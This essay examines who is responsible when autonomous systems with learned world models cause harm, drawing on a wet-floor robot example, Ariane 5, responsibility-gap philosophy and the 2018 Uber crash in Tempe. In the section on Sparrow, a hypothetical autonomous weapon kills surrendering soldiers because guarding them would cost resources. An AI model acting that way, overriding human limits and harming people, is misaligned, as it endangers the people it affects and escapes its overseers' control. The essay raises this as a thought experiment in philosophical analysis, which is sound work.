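# Who answers for an autonomous system's errors once it builds its own model of the world

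## Hand-written models, learned models and the ways of answering for a machine

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions toward a goal, with no person directing each step. Driverless cars, warehouse robots and software agents are examples. Such a system often relies on what researchers call a world model, a representation of its surroundings and of how its actions will affect them. Engineers long wrote world models by hand, as equations, rules and measured constants. Many newer systems acquire theirs through training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers until the model's predictions fit recorded data. Both kinds contain errors, some of which hurt people. Someone may then have to explain the error, repair it, pay for it or take the blame, and these responsibilities may fall to different people.

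### What a world model does

A machine rarely has access to the true state of its surroundings, so it must work from a history of its sensor readings and past actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, defines a world model by two operations on that history. The model condenses the history hₜ into an internal state, zₜ = e(hₜ), and then gives a probability for each possible next state, p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is an action the system might take. The prediction must depend on the action. A program that labels photographs is not a world model, because it does not predict what would happen if the system braked instead of turning.

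The internal state is a summary of the system's history, so it omits some details. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can look the same for finishing a task but differ in the one fact that determines whether an action is safe or dangerous.

Engineers use world models for planning, training and testing. In planning, the model runs while the machine works. Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, used one to plan the movements of a robot arm that pushes a box to a marked spot. At every step, the planner samples possible movements, the world model predicts what the two cameras would show after each, and the planner favours the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal.

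A policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action, can be trained on sequences of events generated by a world model instead of through physical trial and error. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) surveys this approach. The finished policy may never use the world model again, but Wang and colleagues note that it can still carry the model's biases. After a crash, an investigator may therefore need to examine a model that was never on board the machine.

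In testing, the model replaces the real world. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, generates drives through tornadoes, floods and a snow-covered Golden Gate Bridge, and replays recorded drives to see what would have happened had the car gone ahead instead of yielding. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) checked a learned video model against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. It is therefore good enough for choosing between two versions, but not for establishing how often either will fail. The test may also not be independent of the training. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes how a single learned model can be used both to improve a policy and to audit the result. If that model doesn't represent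 wet floors, neither the training nor the audit will reveal the gap.

### The robot on the wet floor

Take a warehouse robot that moves at 5 metres per second and has to stop before a shelf. Braking turns its energy of motion, ½mv², into work against friction, μmgd, where m is the mass, v the speed, g the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²), d the stopping distance and μ the coefficient of friction, a number for how well the wheels grip. The mass cancels, which leaves

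d = v² / (2μg).

The robot stops in 1.8 metres on a dry floor (μ = 0.7) and in 4.2 metres on a wet one (μ = 0.3). If the planner assumes 0.7 and starts to brake 1.8 metres from the shelf, the robot reaches the shelf on the wet floor at about 3.8 metres per second, three quarters of its original speed. The planner's physics is correct except for the value of μ.

In a hand-written model, that number is recorded in a document. One person measured it or looked it up, another approved it, and an investigator can ask both whether they took mopping into account.

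Suppose instead that the developers drive the robot over many floors, record the cameras and wheel speeds, and train a network to predict where the robot will come to rest. The network may not contain the number 0.7 at all. Perhaps the recordings include no wet floors. Or perhaps they do, but the training objective, the score used to adjust the network, measures average error. If 2 per cent of runs are wet and the model misses each of those by 2.4 metres, the wet floors add only about 5 centimetres to the average. A later update may also have spoiled a prediction that was once correct. Or the model may work well in the setting its developers intended, but a customer is using the robot somewhere else, such as a fish market.

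Suliga and colleagues produced something very close to this on real hardware. Their robot pushed the box to its target in 86.7 per cent of runs. When they laid a cloth under half of the track, changing the friction on one side, success fell to 3.3 per cent, or one run in 30. They then kept the original model frozen and trained a correction on three further attempts, 24 camera frames in all, and success rose to 100 per cent. But the correction consists of 29.2 million trained numbers, and the team's analysis of a related correction, for a box with a hidden off-centre weight, did not reveal what physical quantity it encodes. In simulation, that related correction also reduced success on the ordinary, unweighted task from 85.3 to 54.0 per cent.

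Other robotics models are designed to work without an explicit label or term for friction. The model in *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) learns to represent changing conditions without labels for wind direction, payload or friction. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), a robot serves a fried egg from a spatula whose surface the researchers varied to imitate cooking oil. The safety mechanism allows for disturbances in the model's internal predictions but has no term for oil.

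Learned models can contain readable physical quantities, though. Suliga and colleagues cite methods that fit friction as a named parameter, although these need a physics simulator and a suitable set of parameters. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits accurately. When they trained it further to output gravitational forces, the forces fitted no sensible law, and the implied law changed with the sample of data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) then got Newtonian forces to appear inside a transformer by feeding in continuous coordinates, adding noise to the training examples and restricting the network to the most recent positions. Orbits are much simpler than warehouse floors, so the result may not carry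 over, but it suggests that an unreadable model is partly the result of choices its designers made.

### An authored number with too many authors

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket counts against the other half of the contrast, the claim that a hand-written number can be traced to a named person. On 4 June 1996 the launcher veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement, whose software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. A value related to horizontal velocity grew too large for a number conversion, and the main unit and its backup, which ran identical software, both shut down.

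Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values in range. For this variable, the reasoning was wrong. The Board found that project partners at several contractual levels had made the decision jointly. The source code contained no justification for it, and the volume of documentation hid the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had intended that. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier had followed that specification, including its instruction to stop the processor after any such error.

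An assumption in plain code can therefore be nearly as hard to trace to a person as one in a neural network. The Board could still find the fault, however. In just over five weeks it examined the two units from the wreckage, read out their memory, reproduced the failure in simulation and matched it to the code. The repair was also local. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, lists among the corrections switching off the function responsible after lift-off, when Ariane 5 did not need it. Nobody had to worry that this change would make the rocket worse at flying straight, which is roughly what happened to the box-pushing robot.

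### Where an error can enter

Wang and colleagues divide a learned system's path from experience to action and back into six stages, which can guide the search for the source of an error. The stages are functions rather than separate pieces of software, so one network may perform several of them. The robot on the wet floor could fail at any stage.

| Stage | What happens there | A possible failure on the wet floor |
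|---|---|---|
| Data and observation | Training records and live sensor readings come in | The training runs include no wet floor |
| State and memory | The system condenses its history into an internal state | The camera registers the water, but the internal state drops it |
| Prediction | The model predicts the result of each possible action | The state includes the water, but the predicted stop is still 1.8 m |
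| Evaluation and planning | The planner scores the predicted futures and picks one | The prediction is 4.2 m, but the planner puts punctuality above clearance |
| Action and control | Commands reach the motors and brakes | The brake command arrives 0.2 seconds late, and the robot travels another metre |
| Feedback and update | Outcomes enter the records and change later versions | Retraining for carpet spoils the predictions for wet tile |

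They assign a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety goes wrong, and treat later errors as its consequences. If the training data lacked wet floors, the failure belongs to the data, even though the wrong stopping distance first appears in the prediction and the damage appears in the shelf. Errors can also grow from one stage to the next. A planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick actions about which the model is too optimistic. For example, late braking scores well when the model underestimates the stopping distance.

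The update stage can also introduce errors. For example, the robot's planner might propose braking late on wet tile, and an attendant might override it and brake early. If the log pairs the robot's proposal with the safe stop that followed, a model trained on that log will learn to predict that braking late on wet tile is safe.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has limits, because a collision alone cannot establish which stage failed first and some failures may have no single identifiable origin. A full attribution needs the observations, the internal state, the alternatives the model predicted, the action the planner chose, the action the machine carried out and the feedback. An outsider will seldom have all of that without help from the company that built or runs the machine. Good average predictions cannot establish where the fault lies either. In the hidden-weight test, Suliga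 and colleagues trained one correction on the ordinary box and another on the weighted one. The two reduced prediction error by similar amounts, especially for the side camera, but with the weight in place the first succeeded in 6 per cent of runs and the second in 72 per cent.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Even if the records are complete and the error did originate in the missing wet-floor data, that identifies the stage where it arose but leaves open who is responsible, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them in a 1967 essay with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. People thought he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for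 his actions. The word refers to a duty in the first case, a cause in the second and a mental capacity in the third.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt Hart's scheme to machines in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They take human mental capacity for granted and work with four senses of responsibility.

Causal responsibility means being a cause of the event, though not necessarily the only or the main one. Under their test, a factor counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The missing data, the mop and the robot itself all meet this test.

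Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position, such as a test engineer's duty to try the robot on the floors it will run on, or a site manager's duty to report spills. A fair assignment has to be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. An engineer told both to prove the robot safe and to ship it by Friday has a badly designed role, because those two duties can conflict.

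Legal responsibility means being liable to be punished or to pay compensation. It requires both a causal link and a legal duty, according to Porter and colleagues.

A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they were a cause of it, had a practical chance to act otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe each other.

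A robot can be a cause and can have tasks, but in this framework it has no duties and bears neither liability nor blame, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) thought Hart too occupied with liability, and took the basic form of responsibility to be the ability to account for oneself by offering a justification or an excuse. A log file can show what caused a crash, but the developer who left wet floors out of the model can give reasons for the omission, good or bad.

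Porter and colleagues apply the four senses to an imaginary collision at sea. A crewless cargo ship loses its link to the operator on shore and switches to autonomous mode. Salt covers its cameras, a trained classifier fails to identify another vessel in time, and several seafarers die. The operator was supposed to steer but couldn't once the link was lost, so is not morally responsible for the missing command, but might be for failing to raise the alarm. The owner could have kept the lenses clean and could foresee what might happen if they were dirty. It is harder to say what the manufacturer, which judged the classifier safe, could have foreseen. The party that pays may be the one whose fault is easiest to prove, since a claimant's lawyer, they add, may prefer to build the case on the dirty cameras because tracing the classifier's failure back to a person could be extremely complicated.

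### Investigation, assurance and liability

Institutions keep some of these senses apart on purpose. A safety investigation looks for causes to prevent a repeat. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this for transport accidents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of investigation*, its inquiries are fact-finding proceedings not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. The companion rule on *Investigative hearings* adds the aim of preventing accidents. One practical reason for the separation is that people who fear blame talk less. Porter and colleagues mention guidance from NHS England that advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid even the word "cause". They think this worry is overdone, since being a cause is only one of the conditions for liability or blame.

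A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence and made before any accident, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the robot, "dry indoor floors" would be part of the setting, and someone would have to defend that choice.

Liability law determines who pays after harm has occurred. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. In the common-law version that Porter and colleagues set out, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. For products, the maker is usually liable because of a defect, most often a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect. A robot that slides into shelves whenever someone has mopped the floor might well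 be defective even if its developers were careful. The claimant must still connect the defect to the injury, so the records from the six stages remain just as important.

Foreseeability, meaning what a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated, matters most in negligence and in moral blame. Whether an accident was foreseeable depends heavily on how it is described. Anyone who has worked in a warehouse can foresee a wet floor, but a network's developers may have no way of knowing, without trying it, that after a particular update it will treat wet tile like dry tile at 5 metres per second. Somebody looks careless if the accident is described as a robot on a wet floor, but perhaps nobody does if it is described as an unexpected output of a trained network. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in the second description, a harm for which no person can fairly take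 the blame.

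## The argument that nobody can fairly be blamed for a learning machine

Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 article about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. Matthias thought that such machines would cause harm that nobody could justly be held responsible for, and that society could not realistically do without them.

### From the operating manual to a learning rover

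Matthias starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine. The manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a Mars rover falls into a hole while a technician on Earth steers it through a sandstorm using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. Society absorbs the loss and doesn't blame the technician.

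Now suppose the rover learns. It stores an image of each stretch of ground it crosses, together with an estimate of how difficult the crossing was, and steers around ground that resembles the difficult stretches. It falls into a hole again. This time the technician gave no command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover relied on records it had collected on Mars, after the programmer's work was done. The reasoning behind the example is roughly this:

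1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives.
2. The maker of a machine that changes its own rules while it works cannot predict its particular actions, and so does not control them.
3. The user does not control them either. No manual can list them in advance, and the machine is often too fast or too well informed for a person to supervise.
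4. It is therefore unfair to hold the maker or the user responsible for those actions.

In conventional software, according to Matthias, every error is a programmer's error, which someone can find and fix. The undocumented assumption that destroyed Ariane 5 suggests that responsibility was never that clear, but learning machines do differ from conventional software. A network contains no list of what it has learned, so a tester has to infer this from its behaviour. A machine that learns by trial and error on the job must be allowed some errors, or it cannot improve. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible value, yet have no way to predict that particular wait.

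The claim about prediction is much stronger for the lift than for a machine whose training ended before delivery. If the warehouse robot's network stays fixed, anyone who thinks of mopping can wet a floor and see what the robot does. Its developers can run the model, even though they may be unable to read it. Matthias argues that even if 97 per cent of lifts work close to their optimum, an error is still possible, and concludes that such figures are no use in assigning responsibility. This seems too quick, because surgeons and bridge builders routinely act on failure rates, and other people judge them by whether the rate was acceptable and whether they could have lowered it. A manufacturer who expects three lifts in a hundred to fail has foreseen that some will, even without knowing which ones.

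### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to war. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system made no targeting error, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try.

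The programmers are at fault if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. Once the weapon acts on its own experience, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. A commanding officer would answer for an artillery shell that landed off target, because firing it means accepting that risk. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow considers it unfair to make the officer answer for the choice. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

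Sparrow and Matthias disagree about whether unpredictability alone is enough to remove blame. Sparrow accepts that if "autonomous" means only that nobody can always predict what the weapon will hit, the comparison with artillery may be close enough, and then the officer is responsible. In his view, the officer escapes blame only when the weapon has something like desires, beliefs and values of its own. A model that predicts stopping distances has nothing like these. So for machines like the warehouse robot, the case for a responsibility gap depends on Matthias's claim that being unable to predict and control the machine is enough to create one.

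Some who reply to Sparrow look for a responsible person inside the army. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command. A volunteer gives the victims' relatives someone to address, but it is less clear that volunteering makes a person deserve blame for an atrocity they could not have prevented. Sparrow's worry was that the officer would not deserve the punishment.

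### Blame for the decision to deploy

Matthias looks for control at the moment when the rover reaches the hole, but many critics look for it earlier. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann describe a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car during the seizure, but knew that one was possible, could weigh the risk against the wish to drive, and got into the car. Lauwaert and Oimann hold the driver responsible, and think the same reasoning applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon. They also dispute a comparison Sparrow makes with child soldiers. Sparrow thinks that nobody is responsible for the deaths when an army of children kills civilians, but Lauwaert and Oimann expect most people to blame the officer who armed the child.

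Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, granting that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of their dangers. Matthias calls this a different matter and adds that no safer system may have been available. But a victim's family may care most about whether the manufacturer is responsible for selling the lift.

Still, knowingly taking a risk cannot be enough for blame. Every driver knows they might hit a cyclist, and few people would blame a careful driver whose well-maintained tyre burst. The driver with epilepsy looks blameworthy because the risk was high and probably avoidable. A company that replaces people with a safer machine differs from that driver because it reduces risk, even if it cannot predict the machine's errors.

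Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, allows for this difference. Porter treats the use of an autonomous system as delegation. People who delegate a task keep some responsibility for the results, although they lose control and knowledge while the system works. Porter separates whether a harm is attributable to someone, so that it makes sense to assess their conduct, from whether that person is blameworthy.

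In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses a robot to help residents out of their chairs. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and the robot adapts its pressure and speed to each person. One day a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. On Porter's account, the injury is attributable both to the people who assigned the lifting to the robot and to those who designed, constrained and approved it for that job. They are blameworthy if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot did not morally justify the risk. Helping residents and sparing staff heavy work may well justify a small risk. If so, and if nobody was negligent, these people would be answerable for the injury but not blameworthy.

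Whether that is still a gap depends on the definition. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) uses the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition. A gap occurs when something that can act but cannot be responsible does X, nobody else is fully responsible for X, and a normal human who had done X would have been. The care home has no gap if "responsible" means attributable in Porter's sense, but it may have one if the word means blameworthy, since a human carer who wrenched a resident's shoulders because of a lawnmower would probably be blamed.

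### How much someone has to foresee

Lauwaert and Oimann accept that responsibility requires knowledge, but they think knowing what kind of accident could happen is enough. The user of a self-driving car doesn't know when or where it will hit someone, but does know that cars hit cyclists. A user who doesn't know this should, because finding out what might go wrong is part of a user's role. They allow that there may be a responsibility gap where the consequences were truly unforeseeable.

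In another of Matthias's examples, a more advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery, and it injures a small child while galloping around a flat. Nobody predicted the gallop, but the manufacturer could surely have predicted that a robot moving around a family home might run into a child, and could have limited its speed near people, whatever gait it learned.

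As with the warehouse robot, though, whether a danger was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. An engineer can't act on "the robot may cause damage", but can respond to "the robot may slide on a wet floor" with a test and a speed limit. A fair standard would therefore ask whether people could have foreseen the danger in enough detail to take a precaution against it. That standard also casts doubt on Lauwaert and Oimann's view that the most obvious culprit is the user, including the occupant of an autonomous car. The occupant knows that crashes happen but cannot test the software. Elsewhere they accept that information from a machine can reduce a person's responsibility, so that a soldier who fires on a defective drone's mistaken advice is less responsible than one who picks out the target and shoots with a pistol.

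Judgements made after an accident also need some correction for hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, cite research on this bias. An investigator who has seen the robot hit the shelf will find the danger of the wet floor more obvious than it was to the developers.

In *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem* (National Catholic Reporter, 2024), the professors David Danks and Mike Kirby divide responsibility according to what the developers specified. They borrow a medieval distinction between the intellect, which supplies the possible actions, and the will, which chooses among them. If the developers of a self-driving taxi specified how it should behave at crosswalks and it then hits a pedestrian at one, the action came from the "intellect" they supplied, and they are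 responsible. If the crosswalk had unusual markings, or the taxi had learned something its developers did not intend, the action came mainly from its "will", and the taxi is responsible.

This scheme works well enough for explicit rules, but badly for learned models. Developers specify very little of a trained network's behaviour, so the taxi would be responsible for nearly everything it did. *The AI Responsibility Dilemma*, a reply on an online forum, objects that the scheme could give developers bad incentives. A developer who specified less would answer for less. Danks and Kirby say that such taxis almost certainly cannot shape their own values, an ability that most philosophers require of a moral agent. They also do not fully agree with each other on what should follow if the taxi is responsible. In addition, a test team could anticipate an oddly painted crosswalk.

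### Many hands

When several people are responsible for a harm, it can be hard to say how much responsibility each one bears. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate it with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, somebody else had failed to check them, and the ship's design made matters worse. Several people were at fault, and the difficulty is working out each one's share. A responsibility gap is a different problem because nobody is at fault, so better information would not help. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

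From the outside, the two situations can look the same. A driver may share control with an automated system from one company that contains software from another, trained on data from thousands of other drivers, on roads that a public agency regulates. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, use an example of this kind to argue that learning aggravates a difficulty that large organisations already had. They also think that Matthias described only one gap out of four:

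- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own part in a decision to each other. A doctor, for instance, may be unable to tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its result.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get such an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor runs the software.
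- An active responsibility gap exists before any harm, when engineers, managers or users do not recognise their duty to prevent it, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

These gaps need different remedies. A readable model would help the doctor to explain the diagnosis, but an explanation that becomes available only months after an accident does not show that anyone could have prevented the accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations designed so that, for every relevant action of the system, at least one person understands its capabilities and limits and knows that they may have to answer for it. A manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour could then be blamed. Their proposal closes the gap by assigning responsibility before the accident, which is more promising than searching for it afterwards, but it works only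 if the person also has the power to refuse.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

A company could easily satisfy the proposal on paper by naming someone who has little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents in automated systems and their press coverage, and found that blame may go to a person who had only limited control over the machine. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009. The safety operator in the Uber crash in Tempe is an obvious later candidate. Researchers at the University of York use "liability sink" for the legal counterpart, such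 as a doctor who is held liable for an AI system's bad advice.

Matthias feared that blaming people for what a learning machine does would be unjust. In practice, this injustice may take the form of blaming the wrong person, which may hide the gap in responsibility.

Experiments suggest that people are also willing to blame the machine. In one that Stedtler and Leventi summarise, Furlough and colleagues presented a robot as autonomous to some participants and as non-autonomous to others. Participants blamed the non-autonomous robot about as much as environmental factors, but blamed the autonomous robot almost as much as the human. Describing a machine as autonomous may therefore affect where the public directs blame, which gives manufacturers a reason to be careful with the word and perhaps also a motive to use it.

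However, another experiment in the same review found that participants assigned more responsibility to human, computer or robot partners that they perceived as having less agency (the capacity to reason and regulate one's own actions). The two results may not conflict, since perceived agency and described autonomy may be different things, but neither experiment can settle who deserves blame.

### Gaps worth living with

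Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that this is a disaster. Simpson and Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept machines on similar terms, provided the failure rate is as low as technology allows and the risk to each individual is minimized. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the hard question of what counts as reasonable care for a learned system. They also object to letting engineers set the threshold. In medical negligence cases, courts have similarly moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what other doctors should have done.

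Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients does something regrettable whichever patient gets it, and may carry the burden for years. Delegating such choices to a machine could spare people that burden, as long as nobody insists on finding a person to blame. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, mentions Danaher's example of online content moderators, who suffer great psychological harm while protecting other users from traumatic material.

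Mainz and colleagues defend a broader claim that does not depend on tragic choices. Suppose a government can use either officials or an AI system to decide who receives financial aid, and both make the same errors equally often. When an official wrongly refuses someone, the applicant loses money and the official has also done wrong. Mainz and colleagues think it is bad for people to be responsible for wrongdoing, even if nobody ever finds out. Parents whose daughter has been in a fight would hope she did not start it, even if the only recording had been destroyed. This gives the government one reason to prefer the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it, and the applicant might well prefer an official who can explain and apologise.

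Lauwaert and Oimann add that some of the purposes of blame can be achieved without blaming anyone. A programmer may be able to prevent a repeat of the error by correcting the system, and a funeral can honour the dead even if nobody is blamed. The point about prevention is weaker for learned models, because a correction may not work or may spoil something else, as it did for the box-pushing robot. People also have less incentive to be careful if they expect to escape blame.

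### Paying without being at fault

Matthias treated moral responsibility and legal liability together, and concluded that manufacturers could not fairly bear either. The conclusion about liability does not follow. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines a separate liability gap, the risk that injured people will have to bear their own losses. A legislature can close that gap without settling who deserves blame, for instance by making the manufacturer strictly liable. It might do so simply because the manufacturer profits from the machine and can insure against its failures. Matthias himself allows for something similar in his account of the first Mars rover, where he mentions taxes and insurance as ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

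The argument matters for negligence, which depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer could argue, as Matthias does, that nobody could have predicted what the system would do. The claimant's best answer is to describe the harm broadly enough that a precaution against it was available, or to challenge the decision to deploy the system. Under strict product liability, the developer's foresight matters much less, though an unreadable model can still make the claimant's case harder to prove.

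Compensation also leaves some of the original questions open. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may treat damages as an ordinary expense, and that a rule about who pays does not establish what engineers ought to have done. Matthias's argument remains strongest in criminal law, because serious offences usually require intention, knowledge or some other fault. A court can order a company to compensate the people its machine injured even if every developer was careful, but the company's liability does not justify sending a developer to prison.

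## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person to die in a crash with an autonomous test vehicle. The car, a Volvo XC90, had an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing the system, so an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

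The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, describes almost second by second how the system's model of the road went wrong. Many of the errors came from rules that people at Uber had written, so investigators could trace them to particular design decisions.

### The last six seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead and the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour on a dry, lit road. The later classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The system sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other", meaning unknown, but never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

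| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
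| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the system registers an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

Vasquez looked up about a second before impact and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was traveling at 39 miles per hour. She braked only after the car had hit Herzberg.

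The system predicted an object's path from its past positions (its tracking history) and a goal based on its class. It expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to follow that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history and treated it as new. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the system classified Herzberg as a bicycle and, with no history to use, predicted that she would stay where she was. A tenth of a second later it had a little history again and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a cyclist might. By then the sensors had been following her for three seconds as she moved across the road towards the car's lane.

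The system also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB does not explain why Uber left this goal out. Uber knew that people cross outside crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the operators' training included exercises with motorised pedestrian dummies.

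The crash is relevant to Matthias's argument that nobody can fairly answer for behaviour they could not predict. Nobody at Uber could have predicted when and where it would happen, but the company's trainers had foreseen the danger in enough detail to stage it with a dummy. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report.

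### What the one-second delay did

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it held back the brakes for a second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

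If the danger remained afterwards, the car was designed to brake up to its limits only if this could prevent the collision, not just to make an impact less severe. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow gradually.

The delay used up most of the 1.2 seconds that remained, but the braking limits also mattered. Judging from the logged speeds, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Stopping within that distance requires a deceleration of v²/(2d), or about 8.4 m/s². Tempe police found that the car could manage about 9 m/s² on that road, so an immediate full stop was barely physically possible, but the software limited deceleration to 7 m/s². It also limited how fast deceleration could increase to 5 m/s³, so the brakes would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach even 7 m/s². If Uber had removed the delay and allowed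 braking to soften a crash, but had kept both limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 miles per hour. The better chances to save her came earlier, while the system was still predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

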